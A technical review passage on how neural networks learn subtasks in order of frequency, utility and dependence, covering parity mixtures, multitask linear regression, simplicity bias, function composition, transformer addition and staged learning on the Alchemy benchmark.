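Michaud and colleagues used the Adam optimiser to train multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with one hidden layer. MLPs consist of fully connected layers and have no attention. Within a run, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. Networks that were wider or trained on more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The effect of width was noisier, possibly because the starting weights influence which subtasks a small network learns.

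The total loss nevertheless fell smoothly. The ten most frequent subtasks account for almost three quarters of the loss, and the other 490 share the rest, so most of the individual drops are too small to see. Once the network has learned the first n subtasks, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If learning a subtask takes a number of steps proportional to $1/p_i$, which is only a plausible guess in this theory, the n-th one takes about $n^{\alpha+1}$ times as long as the first. The loss then falls as the number of steps to the power $-\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, or −0.29 for α = 0.4.

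### An equation for the time of each drop

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the learning times from a simplified model. It already contains the solution to every subtask, as a function $g_k$ that outputs 1 or −1 on inputs from subtask k and 0 on all others. The model only has to learn how strongly to use each one:

$$f=\sum_k a_k b_k\, g_k$$

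The correct output is $S g_k$, where S is the same for all subtasks. Since only one $g_k$ is non-zero on any input, learning one subtask has no effect on the others. If $R_k$ stands for the product $a_kb_k$ and both weights start equal, gradient descent on the squared error with learning rate η gives

$$\frac{dR_k}{dT}=2\eta\,p_k\,R_k\,(S-R_k)$$

$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S T}}$$

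This is an S-shaped curve with a slow start, as in linear attention. If a single weight replaced the product, every subtask would improve from the first step. Frequency and time appear only as $p_kT$, so with equal starting values every subtask has the same curve, stretched in time by $p_1/p_k$ relative to subtask 1, which gives the $1/p_k$ law.

A real network also has to find the three relevant bits, which takes longer. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues multiplied the exponent by a constant. They trained an MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons on a single subtask and found that a constant of 1/22 fitted its curve. They then trained the same kind of network on five subtasks, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and α = 0.6. Without further fitting, the equation predicted when each of the five began to improve, including the rarest, which takes about 13 times as long as the first. The network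 took longer to perfect each subtask than the equation predicted, because several hidden neurons contribute to a parity and grow at different speeds.

One proportionality constant is enough for all five subtasks because they are equally hard. If subtask k took $c_k$ times as long to learn as a standard one at equal frequency, its learning time at frequency $p_k$ would be proportional to $c_k/p_k$. A subtask with $c_k = 20$ would have to be more than 20 times as frequent as a standard subtask to be learned first. Here all the $c_k$ are equal, so they can't affect the order. The experiments therefore show that frequency can determine the order of equally difficult subtasks, but not that it outweighs simplicity.

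The equation suggests that giving the subtasks different output scales $S_k$ could separate frequency from reducible loss. The early growth rate would be proportional to $p_kS_k$, and the reducible loss to $p_kS_k^2$. A subtask with frequency 0.2 and scale 1 would then grow faster than one with frequency 0.1 and scale 1.5, although the second has more reducible loss (0.225 against 0.2, up to a common factor).

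With a fixed training set, the number of examples matters as well as the number of training steps. The MLP needed about 800 examples of a subtask to learn it. Among the five subtasks above, the most frequent has that many examples in a training set of about 1,350 inputs, but the rarest requires a set of nearly 18,000.

Narrow networks don't always learn the more frequent subtasks first. Among ten trained networks with ten hidden neurons each, Nam and colleagues found one that had learned the fourth subtask but not the third, and another that had learned the third but not the second.

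### A transformer on the same task

Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer with one block and four attention heads on five subtasks, with α = 0.9. They recorded the step at which its output on each subtask reached 5% of full strength. Averaged over five runs, these times grew as $k^{1.9}$, as the equation predicts. The fifth subtask therefore took about 21 times as long to emerge as the first.

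So the order and its timing don't depend on the MLP architecture. But the task doesn't involve in-context learning, which makes this weaker evidence about the earlier experiments. Nam and colleagues also used SGD with momentum rather than Adam, and the choice of optimiser affects the timing.

### When one subtask waits for another

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer MLP with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network began to improve quickly on the rarer task only once it had finished learning the more frequent one. They call this the Domino effect.

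That alone doesn't rule out independent learning. In Nam and colleagues' equation, the subtasks have no influence on each other, yet they can still appear to be learned one at a time. If every $R_k$ starts at a thousandth of its final value, the first of the five subtasks reaches 95% before the second reaches 5%. The timing is stronger evidence against it, because the rarer parity should have taken ten times as long as the other under the $1/p_k$ law but took only about twice as long.

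Liu and colleagues explain this with a simpler optimiser, SignGD, which moves every weight by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. While the network is learning the frequent subtask, that subtask's larger gradient determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned the frequent subtask, that gradient vanishes and the rare subtask determines the directions. The steps are as large as before, so the network now learns the rare subtask as fast as it learned the frequent one. In a model where each subtask is one direction in the space of weights, the ratio of the two learning times levels off at 2 with SignGD, however rare the second subtask is. With SGD the ratio grows in proportion to the ratio of the frequencies, and with Adam it lies in between.

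For more than two subtasks, they propose what they call the Resource model. If $u_k$ is the part of subtask k that the network hasn't learned yet, then

$$\frac{du_k}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_k u_k}{\sum_j p_j u_j+N_0}$$

where $N_0$ stands for movement of the weights that doesn't help any subtask, for instance because of noise. Without the denominator, each subtask would follow its own gradient independently. The denominator shrinks as the network learns, which speeds up whatever is left.

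The table compares the two cases for the five frequencies with α = 0.6. It gives the time until the network has learned 90% of each subtask, relative to the time for the first subtask. The last column is for $N_0=0$.

| Subtask | Share of inputs | Independent learning | Resource model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 9.2 | 2.2 |
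| 5 | 4.5% | 13.1 | 2.3 |

The denominator is the same for every subtask, so it doesn't change their order or relative progress. In both columns, the network has learned 16% of the fifth subtask by the time it has learned 90% of the first. The Resource model therefore contradicts the $1/p_k$ law for learning times but not the ranking by frequency.

Liu and colleagues trained MLPs on the mixture with 500 subtasks, varying the settings of Adam and the steepness of the frequency distribution, and measured how fast the total loss fell. For α = 0.4, for example, the exponent of this decline should be −0.29 if learning times follow $1/p_k$, and −0.40 if the network learns the subtasks strictly in turn, each taking equally long. Neither prediction fitted exactly. With the settings that worked best, the measured exponents tended to lie between the two.

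A separate experiment tested whether the delay comes from sharing weights. The network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output both squares, but y was zero in 99% of the examples. In an ordinary MLP trained with Adam, learning to square y took at least twice as long as learning to square x in almost all of 100 runs. Liu and colleagues then split the MLP into two unconnected halves, one for each number. In most runs, the two halves finished learning at about the same time. With Adam, a rare task is therefore learned only slightly more slowly if it has its own weights, so frequency bias in these networks comes partly from competition for shared weights.

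### Parities built from other parities

In all these mixtures, solving one subtask does not directly help with another, and Michaud and colleagues list this independence as a limitation of their theory. Liu and colleagues tested dependent subtasks by training a small MLP to output three equally frequent parities at once. The first covered bits 1 and 2, the second bits 3 and 4, and the third all four. The network learned the two short parities first and began to improve on the long one right afterwards.

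The long parity might have been learned last because it has more bits. A control experiment replaced it with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as long but does not overlap with the two-bit parities. The network learned this parity much later than the original long one. Length alone is therefore enough for a four-bit parity to be learned after the two-bit ones, and overlap with them lets the network learn it sooner.

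Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, extended the control-bit design so that several control bits can be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the bits that belong to those subtasks. They trained MLPs with Adam on four subtasks of four bits each and on their 16-bit composite. Each of the five tasks made up a fifth of the data, so they also had equal reducible loss. The networks learned the four-bit parities before the composite, an order explained by the number of bits and not by frequency or reducible loss.

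They then removed the four-bit subtasks from the training data. None of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite without the subtasks, whereas 27 of 40 learned it with them within two billion samples, most of these within 200 million. A likely reason is that the first hidden layer computes the four short parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to find all 16 bits at once. Networks with one hidden layer can't combine parities this way and were slower, but 19 of them still learned the composite, so the subtasks must help in some other way too.

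Removing the four-bit subtasks raised the composite's share of the data from 20% to 100%, but the networks still failed to learn it, even though they saw five times as many examples of it within the same number of samples. When one subtask depends on others, making it more frequent at their expense can delay learning it, which the $1/p_k$ law for independent subtasks doesn't account for.

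## Regression tasks that differ in both frequency and complexity

The parity subtasks are all equally hard, so they can't show how much more frequent a complex task must be for a network to learn it before a simple one. Huang and colleagues study a regression model in which they can vary a task's frequency and complexity separately and calculate the outcome. In their model, a task is more complex if its target spreads over more input directions.

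The network is linear, not a transformer, and it does no in-context learning. An encoder compresses an input of 1,024 independent normal components into N numbers, where N is the width. All 32 tasks share this encoder, but each has its own linear decoder, which turns the N numbers into a prediction. The network receives the task's label with every input, so it doesn't have to infer the task. The tasks use perpendicular input directions, so learning one doesn't help with another, and they only compete for space in the encoder.

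The frequency of task k is proportional to $1/k^2$, so the most frequent task makes up 62% of the data and the rarest 0.06%. Within a task, the strengths of the directions also follow a power law. In the main experiments, five directions account for 90% of each task's variance.

### Which features a given width retains

Write $b_{kj}$ for the j-th direction of task k, $\lambda_{kj}$ for the variance of the target along it, and $\pi_k$ for the task's frequency. Each such direction is a feature. The encoder preserves an N-dimensional part of the input space, and $c_{kj}$, a number between 0 and 1, says how much of $b_{kj}$ lies in that part. With the best possible decoder, the error that remains along this direction is $\lambda_{kj}(1-c_{kj})$, so the total loss is

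$$L=\sum_{k,j}\pi_k\lambda_{kj}\,(1-c_{kj}),\qquad 0\le c_{kj}\le 1,\qquad \sum_{k,j}c_{kj}\le N$$

The last condition holds because the directions are perpendicular and the encoder has only N dimensions. To minimise the loss, the network should set $c_{kj}$ to 1 for the N features with the largest $\pi_k\lambda_{kj}$ and to 0 for the rest. This result is Huang and colleagues' theorem, and the product $\pi_k\lambda_{kj}$ is the feature's utility. If two tasks shared a direction, their utilities along it would add up, much as shared directions grow faster in linear attention.

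For example, suppose task A has a frequency of 0.8 and a variance of 1 spread evenly over ten directions. Each direction has a variance of 0.1 and a utility of 0.08. Task B has a frequency of 0.2 and a variance of 1 along a single direction, so that direction has a utility of 0.2. The table shows the best solution at several widths.

| Width | Features retained | Error on A | Error on B | Total loss |
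| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | B's | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | B's and one of A's | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 6 | B's and five of A's | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 11 | All | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |

A network of width 1 that kept one of A's directions instead would have a loss of 0.92. Even at width 10, which is enough to solve A completely, the best solution includes B's feature and leaves out one of A's.

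B's feature ranks first although B appears a quarter as often as A, so frequency alone doesn't determine the ranking. Ranking the tasks by number of directions, fewest first, gives the right order here but not in general. If B's frequency falls below 1/11 (about 9%), A's features rank first even though A is more complex. At 5%, B's feature has a utility of 0.05 and each of A's has 0.095. The ranking also depends on output scale. At the original frequencies, tripling A's outputs raises the utility of each of its features to 0.72, which puts them ahead of B's without changing either task's number of directions.

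Reducible loss gives the right answer only if we compare single features, because a feature's utility is its reducible loss. Comparing whole tasks would favour A, which accounts for 0.8 of the initial loss, over B, which accounts for 0.2. The theorem describes the lowest loss that a given width allows, and any network that reaches this minimum must retain the features that lower the loss most. It therefore isn't independent evidence that networks favour features with more reducible loss. But it does identify the unit to compare in this model, which is whatever fits into one dimension of the encoder.

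### Trained networks of different widths

The minimum could still be hard to reach by training. Huang and colleagues trained networks for 100,000 steps with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The final loss on each task agreed well with the loss predicted from the N features of highest utility.

In a stricter test, each of the 32 tasks had only one direction, and all the directions were equally strong. Utility then depends on frequency alone, as for the parity subtasks, and the k-th most frequent task should require a width of exactly k. The measured widths matched this prediction almost perfectly, apart from small differences at widths that Huang and colleagues hadn't tested. They also extended some runs with multi-directional tasks to a million steps, at six widths from 8 to 256. The error on tasks that didn't fit into the encoder stayed near that of a constant prediction throughout,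 so longer training didn't make up for insufficient width.

The experiments in the appendix also varied complexity. In one set of runs, tasks needed between 4 and 7 directions to cover 90% of their variance, and in another, between 2 and 12. Utility still predicted the losses, but frequency alone no longer predicted which features a network retained. In the runs with the wider range, the third direction of the most complex task ranked above some weaker directions of more frequent tasks.

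For example, suppose the variance along the j-th direction is $j^{-4}$ in one task and $j^{-1}$ in another that is half as frequent. Up to a common factor, the first three utilities are 1, 0.06 and 0.01 for the frequent task, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.17 for the rarer one. The top feature therefore comes from the frequent task and the next three from the rarer one.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a network may learn a frequent task after a rarer one if the frequent task is more complex. The theorem implies this, as the example with A and B shows. But in both sets of runs, they made the most frequent task the simplest and the rarest task the most complex. Frequency and simplicity therefore favoured the same tasks, and the reversals occurred only among the weaker directions. A direct test would use a complex frequent task and a simple rare one.

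### How frequent tasks overwrite rare ones

The theorem specifies which features fit, but it doesn't cover what happens when training pushes a narrow network towards a feature that doesn't fit. Huang and colleagues explain this with gradient interference, in which updates from one task undo those just made for another.

The paper's smallest example has a single neuron and two tasks, each with one direction of equal strength. The neuron points along the frequent task's direction, tilted by a small angle θ towards the rare task's direction. The loss is $\sin^2\theta$ on the frequent task and $\cos^2\theta$ on the rare task. With learning rate η, an update on the rare task multiplies a small θ by about 1 + 2η, and an update on the frequent task multiplies it by about 1 − 2η. G consecutive updates on the frequent task therefore multiply θ by about $e^{-2\eta G}$.

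If η is 0.01 and the rare task comes up once in ten steps, its update increases the angle by 2%, but the nine other updates reduce it by about 17%. Over the ten steps, the angle shrinks to 85% of its previous value. With a second neuron, each task can have its own, so their updates no longer conflict.

For wider networks, they calculate how the loss changes if an occupied encoder dimension turns towards a rare feature by an angle θ. If the current feature has utility μ and the rare feature has utility u, the change is $(\mu-u)\sin^2\theta$. When the current feature has the higher utility, turning raises the loss, so further training reverses the turn. This is why narrow networks forget rare tasks between occurrences.

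They also prove that the frequent tasks' combined gradient on the encoder is at most $2\sqrt{\mu_1\delta}$, where $\mu_1$ is the largest utility among the frequent tasks and δ is how much further their loss can fall. In a network wide enough to learn the frequent tasks almost completely, those tasks therefore leave the rare ones largely undisturbed. But a large δ doesn't imply a large gradient. A narrow network can settle at a solution where δ is large but the frequent tasks' gradient is zero, because any small turn of the encoder raises their loss. The gradient that pulls the encoder back to this solution after a disturbance explains the forgetting better than the size of the remaining loss does.

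To test whether forgetting matters in practice, Huang and colleagues varied the spacing of the rarest task's examples. They withheld the task for G steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, which kept the task's long-run frequency the same. With batches of 512 and a task frequency of 0.06%, the network saw about 20 examples every 64 steps or about 400 every 1,280 steps. Longer gaps reduced how much of the rare task the network learned at every width, but much more so in narrow networks. After each burst, a narrow network briefly represented the task and then lost nearly all of it before the next burst, while a wide network lost less and built on what remained.

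The gap between bursts doesn't change the task's frequency, complexity or utility, or which solution has the lowest loss. None of these properties can therefore fully predict what a network learns when the data arrive in bursts. The losses between bursts show that forgetting accounts for at least part of the effect, but it may not be the only cause. AdamW rescales its steps and the researchers also limited the size of each gradient, so one batch with 400 rare examples may not move the weights as far as 20 batches with 20 each.

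### The order over training steps

The theorem compares the best solutions at different widths. Huang and colleagues expect a single network to learn the features in the same order during training, drawing on the saddle-to-saddle theory of Zhang, Saxe and Latham. They plot the loss on every task throughout their million-step runs. But they use these curves to show that tasks beyond the network's capacity stay unlearned, and don't report the order in which the other losses fell.

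The two orders needn't agree. For a single feature that has its own encoder weight w and decoder weight d, the loss is

$$\pi\,(\sqrt\lambda-dw)^2$$

If both weights start small and equal, gradient descent makes them grow at a rate proportional to $\pi\sqrt\lambda$, not $\pi\lambda$. Nam and colleagues' equation has the same difference, since growth depends on the output scale while reducible loss depends on its square. The rates change again if only one of the two weights has to change. The table applies the three cases to tasks A and B.

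| What training has to change | Rate proportional to | One of A's features | B's feature | Learned first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder only, with a complete encoder | π | 0.80 | 0.20 | A's |
| Encoder and decoder, both starting small | π√λ | 0.25 | 0.20 | A's |
| Encoder only, with decoders always optimal | πλ | 0.08 | 0.20 | B's |

Only the last case matches the order in the theorem. In the middle case, if the product dw starts at 0.001, B's feature takes about 50% longer than A's to reach half its final strength. A wide network would learn B first only if B made up more than 24% of the data, but a narrow one would retain B first from about 9%. Between these two percentages, the order in which a wide network learns the tasks is the reverse of the order in which networks of increasing width retain them.

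In a network with one neuron, both orders could appear in the same run. Starting from very small weights, gradient descent should first align the neuron with one of A's directions, because A's signal grows faster. But B's feature has the higher utility, so this solution is only a saddle point, and the neuron should eventually turn towards B. Checkpoints saved during training would show whether this happens.

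The optimiser also affects the order. The middle case is essentially the two-layer linear network that Dragutinović and colleagues analyse. Under Spectral GD, their simplified version of Muon, frequency would drop out of the calculation, and A's features would finish first because their weights need to change less. Huang and colleagues used AdamW and started with a full-size encoder instead of a small one, so none of these calculations describes their training exactly.

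Huang and colleagues also studied timing in OLMo, a family of open language models, which they trained in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of text. They inserted three-token examples of an artificial task, which was either to compare two numbers or to add them modulo 100, with 100 random tokens standing for the numbers. The rate ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than smaller ones, and not just by memorising, since they also did well on unseen examples. Within a run, the models learned the comparison task and two similar tasks that occur in ordinary text in order of frequency. They learned the comparison task less well when its examples came in bursts up to 100 batches apart, at the same overall rate. Gradients also interfered less in larger models.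 The cosine similarity between the gradients from ordinary text and the comparison task was close to zero in the larger models, but averaged 0.10 and fluctuated widely in the 20-million-parameter model. Huang and colleagues varied only frequency in these runs because they found complexity too hard to define for natural tasks, so the runs don't test whether utility predicts the order in which language models learn tasks.

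### Whether a simplicity bias is a frequency bias

If networks favour features with high utility, they may seem to prefer simple patterns only because those patterns are common. Biderman and colleagues raise this possibility while discussing two kinds of simplicity bias. In the first, networks learn the average of each class, then how the inputs vary together, then more complicated statistics. They cite a similar finding in language models, whose predictions correlate first with unigram probabilities, then with bigrams and then with trigrams. The second is spectral bias, which favours slow waves. Neither kind is a straightforward generalisation of the other, but a bias towards frequent patterns could explain both if simple statistics and slow waves are more common in the data.

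For token counts, simplicity and frequency are partly linked by logic, because a pair of tokens can't occur more often than either of its members in any data. With ten equally common, independent tokens, each token makes up 10% of a text and each pair only 1%. But this compares individual counts. The rules "predict from pair counts" and "predict from single-token counts" both apply at every position, so the rules themselves are equally frequent.

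The same ambiguity appears in research on people. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants learned a simple rule with exceptions. Without a special curriculum, they usually applied the rule alone before combining it with the exceptions. After a block of trials using only the rule, 30.4% adopted the combined strategy in the next block, compared with 11.5% after other strategies. The paper calls this a simplicity bias but also notes that the rule explains much of the variance in the data. A preference for whatever removes the most error would produce the same sequence.

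Separating the two explanations requires patterns of equal frequency. Liu and colleagues' four-bit parity was as frequent as the shorter parities and shared no bits with them, and the network learned it last. Neither frequency nor the total reducible loss of each task can explain that order. Panwar and colleagues' mirrored mixtures of waves also count against the objection, because training was slower when high-frequency waves were the common ones.

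Image classifiers provide another test, because one image can contain several features that each reveal the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which every feature was fully predictive. The paper counts a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. This held for several architectures, on both artificial data and images. The features were equally useful and equally frequent, so neither property explains why the networks relied on the simplest one. The paper tested networks after training, though, so the result doesn't show that they learned the simplest feature first.

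When two features are equally frequent, a model doesn't always rely on the one that looks simpler. In Dragutinović and colleagues' images, the handwritten digit and a single pixel each identified the label every time. The pixel seems simpler, but ordinary gradient descent relied mainly on the digit when the pixel was faint. As they made the pixel brighter, gradient descent relied on it more and lost its advantage over Muon on images without the pixel. Brightness changes the strength of the pixel's signal without changing its frequency or complexity.

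Frequency alone also doesn't predict the order of features in Huang and colleagues' model. If B makes up 30% of the data, its feature ranks above A's in both utility and growth rate, although A is more than twice as frequent. But the model doesn't support a separate simplicity bias. A complex task in this model is one that divides its variance among many features, so each has less utility. Once we know the utilities, the number of directions doesn't help predict which features a network retains.

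Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead treat complexity as a cost of its own. They assume that a network chooses the predictor p that minimises

$$C(p)+N\,E(p)$$

where C is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, E is the average number of extra bits per example due to its errors, and N is now the number of training examples. Like Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, this sets a fixed complexity penalty against evidence that grows with the data.

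For example, suppose a colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and requires 0.20 extra bits per image, while a shape rule takes 500 bits and requires 0.05. The learner switches from colour to shape after 450/0.15 = 3,000 images. If the shape rule took 950 bits to describe, the switch would come after 6,000 images. If instead colour predicted the label less reliably and required 0.35 extra bits per image, the switch would come after 1,500. The frequency of a pattern affects only E, so the learner can choose a simple predictor on small datasets even if that predictor explains less of the data.

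Marty and colleagues tested this with images of digits that also carried a colour and a watermark. The networks classified each digit as above or below 5, and the researchers could adjust how reliably each feature predicted the answer. As the training set grew, the networks changed which feature they relied on, in line with the formula. The experiment varied the amount of data instead of following one network over time.

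It also doesn't fully separate complexity from frequency. Each watermark came from a bank of K random patterns, and the researchers increased K to make the watermark more complex. But if all patterns are equally common, increasing K also means that each one appears in fewer images. If every pattern takes the same number of bits to store, then under the formula, the training set size at which the watermark becomes worth using grows in proportion to K. A learner that needs a fixed number of examples of each pattern would require the same increase.

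## Composed functions and hidden rules: an order that depends on the training data

Huang and colleagues' regression tasks compete for the network's capacity, but none of them builds on another. If one task is a chain of others, a network may learn the parts first because the chain depends on them, and that order is easy to mistake for a preference for simple tasks. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained transformers on such chains and found that the order of learning depended on which chains were in the training data.

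### Chains of simple functions

Each input consists of five tokens that each name a function, followed by six data tokens from a vocabulary of ten. In the experiments on learning order, each function replaces every data token according to a fixed one-to-one table. Each position in the chain has four functions of its own plus the identity, which changes nothing, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. Because the input names the functions, the task involves no in-context learning.

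Suppose the data tokens are the digits 4 0 7 7 2 9. The first function adds 3 to each digit and keeps only the last digit of each sum, the third subtracts each digit from 9, and the other three are identities.

| Step | Function | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Add 3 | 7 3 0 0 5 2 |
| 2 | Identity | 7 3 0 0 5 2 |
| 3 | Subtract from 9 | 2 6 9 9 4 7 |
| 4 | Identity | 2 6 9 9 4 7 |
| 5 | Identity | 2 6 9 9 4 7 |

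The network must write out all five results. This chain counts as a composition of two functions because only two of the steps change anything. The score is the share of correct tokens in the last result, so a network that ends with 2 6 9 9 4 1 scores 5/6. Ramesh and colleagues test each chain on 1,000 inputs, average the scores over all chains with the same number of functions, and plot these averages over training.

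When the training data consisted of single functions and very few longer compositions, the transformer generalised to short compositions first. When the data was 25 chains drawn at random from the 3,125, it was better at the longer ones. Ramesh and colleagues write that this trend disappears with 50 random chains. But a more detailed plot in their appendix shows that a network trained on 50 random chains still generalised poorly to short compositions, so the reversal may only weaken. They conclude that the order depends entirely on the training data, but they don't explain why. Nobody seems to have replicated the reversal yet.

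### Why the training chains matter

When the training data contains single functions, shorter compositions are also more similar to that data. A composition of two functions differs from the nearest single-function chain in one step, and a composition of five differs in four. The number of functions and the similarity to the training data therefore predict the same learning order.

Single functions also allow a shortcut, in which the network applies the function to the original data tokens instead of the previous result. This is always correct for single functions, but in the example it would wrongly give 5 9 2 2 7 0 at step 3. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on compositions of one fixed length, and the networks generalised to most chains only if that length was at least three.

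Random chains are mostly long, because each step has only a one-in-five chance of being the identity. Among 25 of them, about 18 should have four or five functions and only one or two should have fewer than three. The network may do better on long compositions because they look more like its training data.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. At any given position, the identity is as common as each of the four functions, so a short chain shares as many steps with the training chains, on average, as a long one does. If the network treated the identity like any other function, length would make no difference. Several identities in a row might make it harder for the network to keep track of the current step, because they produce identical results. Chance may also play a part, since each option should occur about five times at each position in 25 chains but can easily occur only three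 times. Such gaps matter less with 50 chains.

The data probably has this much influence over the order because the format includes intermediate results. During training, the network predicts each result from the correct previous one, even if it predicted that one wrongly, so it can learn the third function before the first. When Ramesh and colleagues left out the intermediate results, a network trained on 2,000 of the 3,125 chains failed to generalise to the rest.

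### When a later step gets no gradient

If the training data show only the final answer, a later step may get no useful gradient until an earlier one works. Suppose one task needs a single step of strength a, and a second task needs that step followed by another of strength b. Both strengths should be 1. If the tasks have frequencies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, a simple version of the loss is

$$L=\pi_1(1-a)^2+\pi_2(1-ab)^2$$

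and gradient descent changes the strengths at rates proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=2\pi_1(1-a)+2\pi_2b(1-ab),\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=2\pi_2a(1-ab)$$

If a and b both start at zero, b can't grow until the first task makes a grow. After that, a stays at least as large as b until a reaches 1. The composite's strength ab is therefore at most a², so when the single step is at 0.5, the composite is at 0.25 or less. This holds even if the first task makes up only 1% of the data. Without the first task, both strengths would stay at zero, or grow slowly at first if they started from small random values.

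Each step here is a single weight, so the second is no more complex than the first, and nothing in the equations favours simple tasks. The order comes entirely from the second step's dependence on the first. A simplicity bias would produce the same order, but it gives no reason to expect that removing the first task would make the second harder to learn. Michaud and colleagues' networks showed this effect, failing to learn a composite parity when they weren't also trained on its parts.

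There is similar evidence for transformers. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), a transformer trained only on fourfold compositions failed to learn them, while one trained on a mixture of single, twofold and fourfold compositions succeeded. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also finds simple examples necessary when a model learns from rewards for its final answers, a form of reinforcement learning.

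### Addition from the highest digit down

A prerequisite doesn't have to be the part that looks simplest. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. People usually start with the units, because each column's carry goes into the next. The transformers learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, even when the training data listed the answer's digits in reverse. A network ten times larger and a pretrained billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on addition learned the digits in the same order.

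Frequency can't explain this, because every answer contains all four digits. Simplicity can't either, if it means depending on fewer inputs, because the units digit depends on only four input digits and the thousands digit can depend on all twelve. Reducible loss also predicts the wrong order. The thousands digit is 1 or 2 in about eleven twelfths of the sums, so a network that predicts using only the frequency of each value has a loss of about 1 nat on it, compared with 2.3 nats on the units digit.

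A single input digit is more informative about some digits of the sum than others. If one of the numbers starts with a 9, a high thousands digit becomes more likely, but if one of them ends in a 7, the units digit of the sum is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The 7 becomes informative once the carry out of the units column is known. If the carry is 0, the column adds up to at most 9, so the sum must end in 7, 8 or 9. Zhao and colleagues propose that learning the higher digits leads the network to represent carries, which then make the lower digits learnable.

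The researchers tested this dependence by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit. Most of the lower digits stayed close to a 90% error rate, the same as random guessing, after hundreds of thousands of steps. Random answers might harm training by adding noise, so in another run they kept the correct answers but ignored errors on the thousands digit. The lower digits again stayed near 90%. This is strong evidence that the network has to learn the thousands digit before it can learn the others. The evidence that carrying explains this dependence is weaker, because the researchers measured only the networks' outputs.

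The networks learned digits in a different order when multiplying a long number by a single digit. They learned the units digit early and also learned digits from the highest downwards, so the order also depends on the operation.

### Hidden rules on a cube

*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) divides a single prediction into stages. The data come from Alchemy, a benchmark in which potions turn one stone into another. A "chemistry" places eight of the 108 possible stones at the corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone along an edge in a particular direction. A four-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters reads examples from one chemistry and has to predict what a potion does to a given stone. The researchers test it on chemistries it hasn't seen in training.

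Label the corners 000 to 111, and suppose the yellow potion changes the first digit from 0 to 1. In the decomposition version of the task, the examples show only the combined effect of two to five potions, while the question concerns a single one. If the question is what yellow does to 000, the answer is 100. Saha and colleagues define three events:

- A: the predicted stone is one of the eight in this chemistry.
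- B: it is one of the four that yellow can produce, here those whose first digit is 1.
- C: it is the correct stone.

C implies B and B implies A, so the accuracy is a product:

$$P(C)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A\cap B)$$

Accuracy is the product of P(A), P(B | A) and P(C | A∩B), which are 8/108, 1/2 and 1/4 under random guessing. In training, P(A) quickly rises to almost 1. P(B | A) then stays at 1/2 for a long time, which holds accuracy at about 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 12.5%. Once P(B | A) rises, P(C | A∩B) rises soon after. The plateau is longer when the examples combine more potions.

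The cross-entropy loss splits in the same way. Moving from random guessing to certainty reduces it by ln(108/8) = 2.6 nats for the first factor, ln 2 = 0.7 for the second and ln 4 = 1.4 for the third. The first stage reduces the loss the most. However, the network learns the correct half before the exact stone within it, even though learning the half reduces the loss by less.

Increasing the number of potions in the question has no such effect. In the composition version, the examples show single potions and the question involves two to five in a row. Saha and colleagues trained separate networks for each number of potions and found no noticeable difference in learning time.

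### When the stages change places

P(C | A∩B) can rise before P(B | A), because it measures how well the network chooses the exact stone only when its prediction already falls in the correct half. This happens in another version of the task, in which the examples leave out one pair of opposite potions and the question asks about one of them. The remaining examples connect the stones into two separate groups of four, and the answer is always in the group that doesn't contain the starting stone. P(A) rose first, then P(C | A∩B), and finally P(B | A).

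The stones' reward values explain this order. The stone with reward +15 has three neighbours, all with reward +1. Two are in its own group, and the third is the answer. A network that picks randomly among these neighbours chooses the correct group only a third of the time, but whenever it does, it also chooses the correct stone. In the experiment, P(B | A) did temporarily fall below 1/2 while P(C | A∩B) was rising.

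Saha and colleagues then tested the same checkpoints with the starting stone's reward hidden. P(B | A) was now consistently higher than P(C | A∩B), so the order of these two stages depends on which clues the input contains. In both cases, the network narrows down the candidates before finding the answer, but it uses a different feature to narrow them.

The stages also depend on the training settings. For each version of the task and number of potions, the researchers ran 54 combinations of random seed, weight decay and minimum learning rate. The table shows how many runs completed each stage of the decomposition task.

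| Potions per example | A | B given A | C given A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 72% | 44% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 30% |
| 5 | 100% | 37% | 13% |

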